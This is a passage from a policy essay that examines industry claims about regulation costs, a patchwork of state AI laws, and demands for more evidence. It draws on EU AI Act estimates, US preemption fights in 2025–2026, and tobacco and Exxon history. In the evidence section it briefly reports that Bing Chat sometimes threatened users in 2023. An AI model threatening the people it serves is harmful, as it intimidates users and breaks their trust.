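| 5% | €1.2 billion |

The share of AI systems covered makes far more difference than the allowance for existing work. Mueller agreed, writing in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk". He argued that high-risk sectors made up about 35% of the economy. CEPS, the think tank that had worked on the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the law covered particular uses within those sectors, not everything a school or hospital might do with AI. It noted that the Commission expected a share between 5% and 15%. The consultants'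 10% was still a guess, and Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, objected that the draft's broad definitions might include basic software.

The lower total also leaves out some costs. Paying outside bodies to certify the systems would raise it from €2.4 billion to €4.4 billion. Most of the experts at the consultants' own workshop thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. The consultants did not estimate the cost of the time companies would spend waiting for certification before they could sell anything. In a summary table, the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives lower compliance costs of €6,000 to €7,000 per application at the start and €5,000 to €8,000 for recurring work.

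The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so nobody yet knows who was right. When it proposed the delay, the European Commission acknowledged that late standards and guidance could significantly increase compliance costs. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE now puts the cost at about €3.3 billion a year (Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*). That is well below the €10.9 billion a year that Mueller forecast for 2025, but The Parliament Magazine still used a €31 billion figure in a headline in March 2026 (*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*).

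### The case for small firms

The claim about small firms has better support than the €31 billion figure. A company that sells high-risk AI needs a quality management system, a set of documented procedures that an outside body audits. The consultants estimated that a company with 100 employees and no such system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and certify its first product, and €71,400 a year after that. Mueller's figure of "up to €400,000" for a small business is roughly the sum of €330,000 and one year's €71,400. He calculated that this would take about 40% of the profits of a firm with a turnover of €10 million.

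Many of these costs vary little with company size. Under the consultants' formula, a firm with 100 employees would spend at least €264,000 in the first year, or about €2,600 per employee, while a firm with ten would spend at least €177,000, or about €17,700 per employee. The European Commission conceded that small firms with high-risk products would face "similar costs as large companies", but it did not want to exempt them because a small software company can reach millions of people. Instead, it offered them help and supervised testing.

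The concern about small firms is therefore real, but large companies also find it useful. Leach is sceptical of Altman's request that new laws spare "smaller companies", because the largest technology firms often buy start-ups or hire away their staff. Still, an exemption for small firms would leave the burden on companies like OpenAI, so Altman was not obviously using small firms to protect his own. Legislators can find out whether a company is doing this by offering the exemption. SB 1047 in effect exempted small firms through its $100 million threshold, yet many companies and investors continued to oppose it on behalf of start-ups. Their one remaining reasonable argument was that start-ups build their products on large models, and would suffer if the developers of those models raised prices or stopped releasing them for free.

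### Smoke-free restaurants

Restaurant owners predicted much the same harm from smoking bans as AI companies predict from safety rules, and researchers could check the prediction against tax records. Beverly Hills banned smoking in restaurants in 1987. The Beverly Hills Restaurant Association said its members had lost 30% of their business, and the city weakened the ban within months. Sales tax records showed no such fall. The association's president later said the tobacco industry had organized the group.

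In 2003 Michelle Scollo and colleagues reviewed 97 studies of how smoke-free laws affected restaurants and bars. They recorded who had funded each study, whether it was peer reviewed, and whether it used objective data such as tax receipts or only owners' impressions. They found that 94% of the studies with tobacco industry support concluded that the laws hurt business, while none of the others did. The studies that found harm were also much more likely to rely on owners' impressions, and none of the best-designed studies found any harm.

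Some of the owners may have been sincere, since they could see smokers leave but not who would come instead. Bars also had more reason to worry than restaurants. Scott Adams and Chad Cotti found in 2007 that American smoking bans had little effect on restaurant employment but reduced employment in bars, especially where many people smoked.

### Basel III

After the 2008 crisis, regulators negotiated Basel III, an international agreement that requires banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money and less with debt. Banks argued that this would raise their costs, so they would lend less and everyone would be poorer. In June 2010 the Institute of International Finance, a global association of banks, forecast that the reforms would leave output in the United States, the euro area and Japan 3.1% lower by 2015, with 9.7 million fewer jobs. That December a group of officials working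 with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimated that the reforms would reduce output by at most 0.22% from its expected path, with the largest drop coming after almost nine years.

The bankers' forecast was about fourteen times as large as the officials'. The bankers assumed that banks would have to raise a lot of capital quickly, from investors who would demand high returns, and would pass the cost on to borrowers. They also modelled a wider set of rules and an earlier, stricter draft, while the officials modelled the final agreement, which gave banks until 2019 to comply fully.

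Stephen Cecchetti, who had led the officials' group, reported in 2014 that banks had increased their capital substantially, mostly by keeping profits they might have paid to shareholders. Interest margins had fallen, and lending had grown outside Europe. But he was judging his own forecast, and very low interest rates had made borrowing cheap. Reint Gropp and colleagues later studied a sudden increase in capital requirements for large European banks in 2011 and found that the banks met it mainly by lending less. The bankers were right that higher requirements can reduce credit, but Basel III's long timetable let banks comply more easily by building up capital from profits.

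### Climate models and acid rain

From the early 1990s, the American Petroleum Institute and its allies paid a small group of economic consultants, many of them at the firm Charles River Associates, to estimate the cost of carbon taxes, the Kyoto Protocol and later climate bills. The historian Benjamin Franta traces their work in *Weaponizing economics* (2022). He argues that their models exaggerated the costs and ignored the benefits of avoiding climate damage, and that politicians and journalists often presented the results as independent.

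In June 2017 President Trump said that the Paris climate agreement could cost America 2.7 million jobs by 2025. The figure came from a study by the consulting firm NERA for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and another business group. Some of the people who wrote it had also worked on the earlier studies. NERA replied that it had not weighed the agreement's costs against its benefits, and that Trump had used its results selectively. A study can reasonably count only costs, as long as nobody uses it alone to judge whether the policy is worthwhile. Franta can show what the economists left out, but he cannot compare most of their forecasts with results, because the United States did not adopt the policies.

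To reduce acid rain, Congress in 1990 limited the sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit and let them trade permits. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, report early industry estimates of up to $1,500 for each ton removed. By 1999 a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Devices called scrubbers removed about 95% of the sulphur from exhaust gases, where analysts had expected 80% to 85%. Some power stations could burn a mixture containing 40% low-sulphur coal, where engineers had expected only 5%. Railway deregulation also made it cheaper to bring that coal from the west.

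The comparison makes the programme look slightly better than it was, because it uses the highest of the early estimates and because a permit price measures the cost of removing one more ton, which can differ from the average. The total cost of the first phase was about what the government had predicted, because some companies had already built expensive scrubbers. Permit prices briefly passed $1,500 in 2005, when companies expected much stricter limits.

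### How accurate cost estimates usually are

Well-known cases like acid rain may not be typical. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predicted and actual costs for 28 rules, mostly American and covering pollution and workplace safety. It counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 25% of the later figure. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three.

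These were the regulators' own estimates, and part of the error came from rules that achieved less than planned. A 1976 standard for coke ovens cost the steel industry far less than expected, mainly because many plants did not fully comply. Harrington and colleagues found that the American environmental and workplace safety agencies underestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they overestimated it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites later reviews by Resources for the Future, where Harrington and Morgenstern worked, in which regulators had also overestimated the benefits of 10 out of 22 rules by at least 25%.

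Industry's cost estimates seem to be less accurate than regulators'. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) summarizes a 1997 study by Hart Hodges that focused on industry estimates. In 11 of the study's 12 cases, the initial estimate was more than double the later one. In 2005, the White House budget office found a more even split among regulators' estimates, with 16 too high, 12 too low and 12 about right.

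Simpson, an economist at the Environmental Protection Agency, also doubts that regulators are biased. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, and a regulator correctly predicts an average of $100 million. The prediction will be either twice the real cost or two-thirds of it. The average ratio of predicted to real cost is therefore 1.33, which looks like overestimation even though the regulator made no mistake. In a sample of 18 rules, Simpson found no clear bias but very large errors, with predictions ranging from one-fifth to eleven times the later cost.

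When cost estimates run too high, one likely reason is that companies find cheaper ways to comply once they have to look for them. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 13 major environmental rules and found that for nearly 70% of them, companies complied in substantially different ways from those the government had expected. Another likely reason is that regulators get much of their data from the companies, which have a reason to exaggerate. Companies will also complain if an estimate is too low but have no reason to complain if it is too high, so regulators tend to correct only the low estimates.

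Regulators also often soften a rule after estimating its cost, without updating the estimate. In these cases a company's warning may have been accurate when it was made. The warning can also help prevent the costs the company predicted, if legislators respond by allowing more time and engineers use it to find a cheaper method. Harrington and colleagues point out that during the two years when regulators were writing rules on gases that damage the ozone layer, chemical companies worked hard on substitutes. An immediate ban might have cost closer to what the companies had feared.

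Regulators sometimes underestimate costs too. When the Environmental Protection Agency banned the pesticide aldicarb, it correctly predicted which substitutes farmers would use but overestimated how well they would work. Official estimates also usually leave out managers' time and the investments that companies decide not to make. After Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that annual reports on financial controls would cost an average company $91,000 a year, not counting auditors' fees. In a 2005 survey by an association of financial executives, 217 mostly large companies reported spending an average of $4.4 million in the first year, including auditors' fees.

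Many proposed AI rules resemble Sarbanes-Oxley more than the acid rain programme, because they require companies to write documents and pay for audits. It is harder for a company to find a cheaper alternative to an audit than to switch to cleaner coal. However, much of the €29,277 compliance cost in the AI Act study was for paperwork, and AI models can now do a good deal of that.

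## The argument against a patchwork of state laws

A company that sells AI throughout the United States could face fifty different state laws. Critics call this a patchwork and argue that the differences raise costs and confuse firms, so Congress should replace the state laws with a single federal rule.

The size of the problem depends on how much the laws differ. Suppose a firm spends F dollars complying with one state's law, and a share s of that work also counts towards complying with each of the others. If n states have laws, the firm pays:

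cost = F × [1 + (n − 1) × (1 − s)]

If each state law would cost a firm the same amount to comply with on its own, ten laws with nothing in common cost ten times as much as one. If 90% of the work for the first law carries over to each of the others, all ten cost 1.9 times as much as one, which is less than two completely different laws would cost.

Some people who make this argument want Congress to write a national standard that overrides state law, while others want Congress to bar state laws and put nothing in their place. Both proposals would end the patchwork, but the second group also needs to show that AI requires no new rules. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy arm of a political action committee funded partly by a16z, has made that case openly. According to Business Ghana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, he supports preempting state laws even without new federal protections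 for consumers, because he thinks existing laws on fraud and defective products are enough.

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reviews the history of earlier technologies and shows that Congress seldom preempts state law without a federal replacement. A partial exception is a 1978 law that stopped states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services while Congress was reducing its own controls. Even then, the federal government continued to regulate airline safety. The paper adds that the Supreme Court does not let Congress bar states from regulating a field unless federal law also regulates the private parties in it.

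### A thousand bills and a moratorium

In May 2025, *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) said that legislators had introduced a thousand AI bills in just over four months, or almost eight a day. Supporters of preemption soon repeated the figure. Michael Richards (2025) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce used it to argue that a "fragmented regulatory landscape" was holding back prosperity and hurting small businesses most.

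Five days after Frazier and Thierer's article, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2025) counted only about 550 AI bills, in at least 45 states. The article's larger count included some federal bills, and the two counts were probably also based on different definitions of an AI bill. Most bills never become law. States passed 107 AI laws in 2024, according to New York University figures that Fu and Phillips-Robins cite.

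House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to that year's budget bill. The moratorium exempted some general laws but set no federal standard. In their memo for Thierer's hearing on May 21, Republican staff also asked how much a patchwork of state laws was "undermining American competitiveness", according to the R Street Institute. Thierer argued on behalf of small firms. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him asking legislators to imagine an entrepreneur "sitting in a dorm room or garage" who faces hundreds of different definitions and requirements.

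The House passed the bill the next day by a single vote. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, partly to satisfy the rules for budget bills. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with him that had exceptions for laws protecting children and artists. She then decided the exceptions were too weak and proposed removing the moratorium. On July 1 the Senate agreed, 99 to 1.

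The moratorium had more support than the vote showed. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, but Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had lost Blackburn's support. The opposition was still broad. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected, and the NCSL had complained that the moratorium would also nullify existing laws. Whatever these officials thought of AI, they had an interest in protecting their own powers.

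### The executive order of December 2025

Supporters of preemption tried again within months. In September, Representative Darrell Issa, a California Republican, chaired a hearing on what its title called the "Californication" of AI policy. He said the country could not produce the next generation of AI "with a patchwork of conflicting state laws" (Bloomberg Government's *‘Californication’ of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules*, 2025). At another hearing that month, the president of the Consumer Technology Association asked for a ten-year pause on state and local AI laws. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings opposed her, pointing to more than 100 measures that 38 states had enacted (Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Warned of Risks in Chilling State AI Regulation*).

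In November President Trump wrote that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard". House leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, but the majority leader, Steve Scalise, said in December that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, noted that a separate bill seemed unlikely to get the 60 votes it would need in the Senate because two Republican senators, Blackburn and Josh Hawley, were opposed.

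On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot repeal a state law, so he relied on lawsuits and federal funding. He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). He also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) found that of the agencies with a March 11 deadline, only the Justice Department met it.

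The task force's main target was Colorado, the only state whose law imposed broad duties on developers. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and Jung reports that the court blocked it three days later. No court decided whether the law was valid, because Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement on May 14. The lawsuit may have hurried Colorado's legislators, but they had already postponed the law once, and Polis had expressed doubts about it long before the order.

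Other states kept legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, says state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. The White House had given no sign of withholding money. But it had put direct pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

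### The proposals of 2026

From March, the administration focused on Congress. Most of the year's proposals offered some federal rule in exchange for preemption, but the offers varied greatly.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | What would apply instead |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Blackburn's draft, March | Laws that conflict with the bill | Rules on consumer safety, children, platforms' liability and intellectual property |
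| White House framework, March | Laws that impose "undue burdens" | A "minimally burdensome" standard with no new agency |
| Great American AI Act, draft, June | Laws aimed at developing models, for three years | A national framework for developers |
| FTC's proposed policy statement, July | Laws that conflict with federal regulation | Existing law on deception |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Federal duties on the same subjects |
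| Senate negotiators' draft, September | State AI laws | A duty of care, and power to block unsafe models |

The technology industry praised the White House framework, which would preempt state laws and shield developers from lawsuits (Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws*, 2026). The June draft had less support, although Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had written it together. It left states free to regulate how people use AI, but Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs a House Democratic panel on AI, still denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt the states. AI companies also differed in what they wanted. Anthropic wanted courts to read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in the states' favour.

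In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. Its supporters said uniform standards would avoid a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That month the FTC asked for comments on its policy statement, which described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" wherever the law conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

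By mid-September House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The companies' White House Accord later that month was voluntary and left state laws in force. In November Democrats won the House. On November 19 Trahan published an explanation of the FRONTIER Act that called for "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. This would undo much of the uniformity the bill's supporters had promised in July. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals, and Broadband Breakfast reported that sponsors were rewriting the leading bill to protect stronger state rules.

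### Smoking rules in towns and cities

In the 1980s many towns and cities began to restrict smoking in restaurants and workplaces. Tobacco companies had lobbyists in every state capital but could not send one to every town council. So they asked state legislatures to pass a mild statewide rule and bar local governments from adopting stricter ones, a practice called preemption. In public they argued that rules should be uniform. Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, explained the real reason in a 1995 interview: "We could never win at the local level." Tina Walls, a Philip Morris executive, told colleagues in 1994 that preemption moved the fight to state legislatures, where the company was stronger.

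North Carolina's legislature passed such a law in 1993, but local governments could still adopt rules until October 15. Elizabeth Conlisk and colleagues found that dozens of localities rushed to do so in the three months before the deadline. After that, the law stopped councils from adopting rules that many communities clearly wanted.

Paul Mowery and colleagues compared states with and without preemption in 2012. States with preemption had fewer local smoking rules, and fewer of their indoor workers had smoke-free workplaces. Smokers there were also less likely to support such rules. States where smoking restrictions were unpopular may have been more likely to adopt preemption. Mowery's team adjusted for other differences between states but could not rule this out entirely.

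The number of states that preempted local smoking rules in workplaces or restaurants fell from 19 at the end of 2004 to 12 five years later, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Several states replaced their weak statewide rules with strict statewide bans, which were just as uniform.

Uniform rules had little practical value for a restaurant, which serves its customers in one town. An AI developer sells the same model everywhere, so it has a much better reason to ask for a single rule. Crawford's admission does not show that AI companies have the same motive, though some may also prefer to lobby one legislature instead of fifty.

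### State lending laws before 2008

North Carolina passed the first broad state law against predatory mortgage lending in 1999, and other states followed. These laws limited high fees and other terms that could trap borrowers. National banks complained that they could not run a national business under so many different rules. In January 2004 their federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, exempted them from most of these laws and substituted its own weaker rule against lending without regard to a borrower's ability to repay. Fees from the banks it supervises fund the office, which gave it a reason to make a national charter attractive.

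The economists Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani estimated in 2017 that the exemption increased annual lending by 11% from 2004 to 2006. House prices and employment rose faster where banks had gained the most freedom, then fell sharply. In a later paper with Sanket Korgaonkar, they found that the exempted banks used more penalties for early repayment and that competing lenders responded by making their own loans riskier.

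State laws did restrict lending, as the banks had argued, but some of that lending was dangerous. Preemption still played only a small part in the 2008 crisis, because independent mortgage companies, which remained subject to state laws, made most of the risky loans. In 2010 Congress narrowed the power of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to override state consumer laws.

### California's cars

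California set the first American limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. Car makers opposed them, then argued that Los Angeles smog made California a special case and that no other state needed such rules. They asked for national standards only when New York and Pennsylvania began to consider rules of their own. In 1967 Congress overrode state emission standards but let California apply for a waiver to keep stricter ones. Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards, but not to write standards that differ from both California's and the federal ones. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that car makers came to accept two sets of standards, but no more than two.

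Much of this arrangement worked as Congress had hoped. In 2006 the National Research Council found that California had served as a laboratory for cleaner car technology, and federal regulators often adopted its standards later. But state rules can have less effect than they appear to. Federal rules applied to the average of all the cars a company sold nationwide, so a company that sold cleaner cars in California could sell dirtier ones elsewhere. Lawrence Goulder and colleagues modelled state limits on cars' greenhouse gases in 2012 and estimated that this would cancel most of the reduction from new cars.

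The waiver also meant that the rules companies faced could change under a new president. The Bush administration refused one for greenhouse gases, Obama's granted it, Trump's withdrew it in 2019 and Biden's restored it. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions cancelling several other waivers, and California and other states sued.

Car makers disagreed about how much a single national standard mattered. In 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed on emission limits directly with California. General Motors and Toyota went to court to support Trump's withdrawal of California's authority to set its own limits, then dropped out of the case after he lost the 2020 election.

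### How much state AI laws conflict

Most state AI laws differ without strictly conflicting, since a company can obey one without breaking another. For example, California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. A developer that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines, and it can use much of the same report for each.

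Most state AI laws passed in 2024 had little to do with building models. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that 22 states banned AI-generated child abuse material or other sexual images made without consent, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Sixteen set up bodies to study AI, and 15 funded research. A bill that funds research in one state requires nothing of a developer in another, but such bills still add to counts like Frazier and Thierer's. In September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins called the threat of conflicting laws on model development "plausible, but unrealized".

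States have since passed more laws on advanced models, but they have borrowed from each other. Illinois built on the laws in California and New York and added a requirement for independent audits. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) argues that these states are more likely to create a "de-facto national standard" than a patchwork. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for state and federal safety laws. The three laws support his point, though they cover only the largest developers. Companies that use AI to screen tenants or job applicants face more varied rules, and small firms are more likely to be among them.

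If Knapp is right, the industry has a different complaint, about who makes the rules. Thierer warns of a "Sacramento Effect", in which California's rules bind companies everywhere. Voters in Ohio cannot vote out California's legislators, who have little reason to count costs that fall on Ohio. This is a serious objection, but it is not an objection to a patchwork, because a developer that follows California's law across the whole country is already following a single standard.

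### Who should make the rules

The case for a federal rule is strongest for the development of large models. Training a model costs a great deal and serving another customer costs little, so a developer cannot sensibly build a separate version for each state. The federal government also has experts on weapons and cyberattacks whom most states could not hire. Even similar state laws bring legal costs for small firms, because they have to check each law for differences.

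Congress has also acted quickly when one state went too far. In 2016 it replaced Vermont's law on labelling genetically modified food with a much weaker federal standard less than a month after the law took effect. Most experts thought these foods posed no additional risk, and about half the states were considering similar labels. Supporters of preemption can cite this as a success, but it also suggests that Congress can wait for a harmful state law to appear before preempting.

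The strongest reason to let states regulate AI is that they are the ones legislating. Congress has passed a few narrow measures, such as a 2025 law against sexual deepfakes, but no general law on AI safety. If Congress barred state laws before passing one, AI companies would have less reason to accept it. In the late 1980s, for example, food manufacturers facing a growing number of state labelling bills lobbied for a national rule, and Congress passed a tough one that states could enforce but not change.

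States can also try different rules and see which work. If Illinois's audits find nothing useful, other states need not copy them, whereas a mistake in a federal law would apply everywhere. Uniform rules also carry a risk for the industry. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that critics accuse both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration of slowing innovation far more than safety requires, and a company that dislikes a national regulator's decision cannot try its product in another state.

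## The argument that the evidence is not yet strong enough

Opponents of a rule can also accept that legislators may need it one day but say that nobody yet knows enough to write it. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, and other members of Congress made this argument against SB 1047, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach built on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, quotes both remarks and argues that demanding too much evidence can make it harder to get any.

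### How the demand delays a rule

Legislators never have complete proof, so they have to decide how likely a harm must be before they act. As in the arithmetic on innovation, a rule that costs C and would prevent a loss of H is worth adopting if the probability that the danger is real is higher than C ÷ H. A rule that costs $1 billion and might prevent a $20 billion loss is worthwhile if that probability is above 5%. A legislator who insists on 95% certainty would reject the rule at any probability between 5% and 95%.

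Cheap rules thus need less evidence than expensive ones. Printing a warning on a cigarette pack cost almost nothing, and by 1965 the Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Yet a cancer doctor told Congress that year to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". (This is one of the quotations in Casper and colleagues' guessing game.)

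Waiting for better evidence is sensible if it will arrive soon and could change the decision, and if little harm will happen in the meantime. The last condition did not hold for smoking or climate change. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, and much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries. By the time the damage was obvious, past smoking and emissions were already going to cause much more.

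The companies a rule would cover often hold the data that could settle the question. Jones and Sunderland consider this an advantage that even cigarette makers lacked. Outsiders could count smokers' deaths without Philip Morris's help, but they can't find out how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice without seeing its conversations. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened users. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

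Delay also helps opponents of new regulation, because passing a law is harder than blocking one (the status quo advantage). They can block a bill without showing that a product is safe, by keeping the question open until the legislative session ends and doing so again the following year.

### Cigarettes, 1953 to 1972

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Large studies of patients had linked smoking to lung cancer, and scientists had just reported that painting cigarette tar on mice caused tumours. Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that the executives decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly.

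The tobacco companies' adviser was John Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and had given up smoking for his health. The historian Brandt writes in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* that Hill advised against attacking researchers personally or simply assuring people that cigarettes were safe. Hill thought the public would distrust advertising as self-interested but would trust science. His staff began looking for scientists who doubted the link between smoking and cancer or had other theories about what caused the disease.

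On January 4, 1954, the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. The text, which appears in the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *TIRC Announced*, is milder than its reputation. The companies conceded that "doctors of professional standing" had conducted the mouse experiments, but cited unnamed authorities who said "there is no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They said they believed their products were not harmful, and promised to pay for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity".

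Some of this was defensible in January 1954, because the first large studies to follow smokers over time did not report their results until later that year. But in 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed the published research for his company and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm the link. British companies called the evidence "conflicting and very incomplete" in 1956, according to a chronology in the UCSF Industry Documents Library. American companies were still disputing the link long after the Surgeon General's report, when the evidence had become much stronger.

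The best-known document from this period is a 1969 proposal from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson for putting text about health in its advertisements. "Doubt is our product," the writer explained, because it was "the best means of competing with the 'body of fact'" in the public's mind. Critics seldom quote the next part. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* records the writer's hope that a controversy would give the company a chance to "put across the real facts about smoking and health". The writer may have believed the industry's case and still wanted to create a controversy for commercial reasons.

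A 1972 memo is stronger evidence of a deliberate policy, because its writer was describing what the whole industry had done. Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the companies' trade association, told the institute's president that for nearly twenty years the industry had followed a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" (reproduced by SourceWatch).

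Tobacco companies later made the opposite claim. In 2007 the historian Robert Proctor said that companies facing lawsuits from smokers were arguing that everyone had always known cigarettes were dangerous, so smokers had only themselves to blame (Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007)).

### Exxon's research and its advertisements

Journalists revealed in 2015 that Exxon's scientists had warned its managers about global warming since the 1970s. The company said reporters had picked out the worst sentences, and challenged people to read all the documents and decide for themselves. Supran and Oreskes (2017) took up the challenge in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They read 187 documents, including advertisements that Mobil and later ExxonMobil placed on the opinion pages of the New York Times, and recorded whether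 each accepted that people were warming the planet.

They treated doubt that the planet was warming as reasonable up to 1990, and doubt that people were the cause as reasonable up to 1995, because the UN's climate panel reached those conclusions in those years.

| Type of document | Number read | Share accepting human-caused warming, among those that took a position |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 83% |
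| Internal documents | 32 | 80% |
| Other publications, such as conference papers | 47 | 66% |
| Newspaper advertisements | 36 | 12% |

Of the advertisements that took a position, 81% expressed doubt. The coding seems reliable, since the two researchers agreed on the overall position of 89% of the 36 documents they both coded separately.

ExxonMobil objected that the study treated Exxon and Mobil as one company, although they merged only in 1999. If Exxon did the research and Mobil bought the advertisements, neither company contradicted itself. In a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes answered that Mobil had also done mainstream climate research before the merger, and that the merged company had continued to publish doubts. In one advertisement from 2000, it dismissed a government climate report as relying on "unreliable models". Supran and Oreskes also searched for advertisements they had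 missed. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 28 (72%) expressed doubt. That share is lower than the original figure, but the advertisements still differed greatly from what the company's scientists were writing.

In 2023 Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked the accuracy of the company's own forecasts in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*. They found 16 temperature projections in documents from 1977 to 2003, 12 of them from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, often with outside researchers. Depending on the method, between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, meaning that they differed from the observed warming by no more than the margin of statistical error. On average the scientists had predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, which matched independent forecasts.

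The study also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than predicting no change in temperature. Exxon's own models averaged 72%. The forecasts that James Hansen of NASA presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023).

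Exxon's scientists could not be sure in 1982 that their forecast would turn out to be right, so its accuracy does not show that they knew what would happen. They wrote that year that there was "no unambiguous scientific evidence" of warming so far. But the results make it hard to argue that the company doubted other people's models because it had better ones. Supran and Oreskes aren't neutral, since they have given expert help in some of the lawsuits against oil companies, but most of the documents are public and anyone can repeat the count.

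### What internal documents add

In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in a memo that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. A leak of the company's papers in the 1990s made the memo public, according to PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo*. In April 1994 the heads of seven cigarette companies, including Brown & Williamson, swore to a House committee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

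Lawsuits later forced companies to release far more internal documents. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026), a paper about an AI tool for searching such records, says that one archive holds about 150 million pages. Akselrad and Proctor warn against taking the documents at face value, because some employees wrote memos with a future lawsuit in mind. Even a candid memo shows only what its writer thought, and the company's directors may have thought something else.

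Only limited evidence is available from inside technology companies. Jones and Sunderland cite a Reuters report that Google had lawyers and public relations staff review research on "sensitive topics", and that reviewers had at least three AI papers changed to portray Google's technology less negatively. They also cite former Meta researchers who said in 2025 that managers had shut down studies of harm to children. These cases show that some companies controlled what their researchers published, but not that the developers of advanced AI privately know of a danger they deny in public.

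There may also be less written evidence to find. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put worries about a product in writing, since opponents could use the documents against them in court. Casper and colleagues conclude that companies have a reason not to document risks unless the law requires it.

### Calls for evidence-based AI policy

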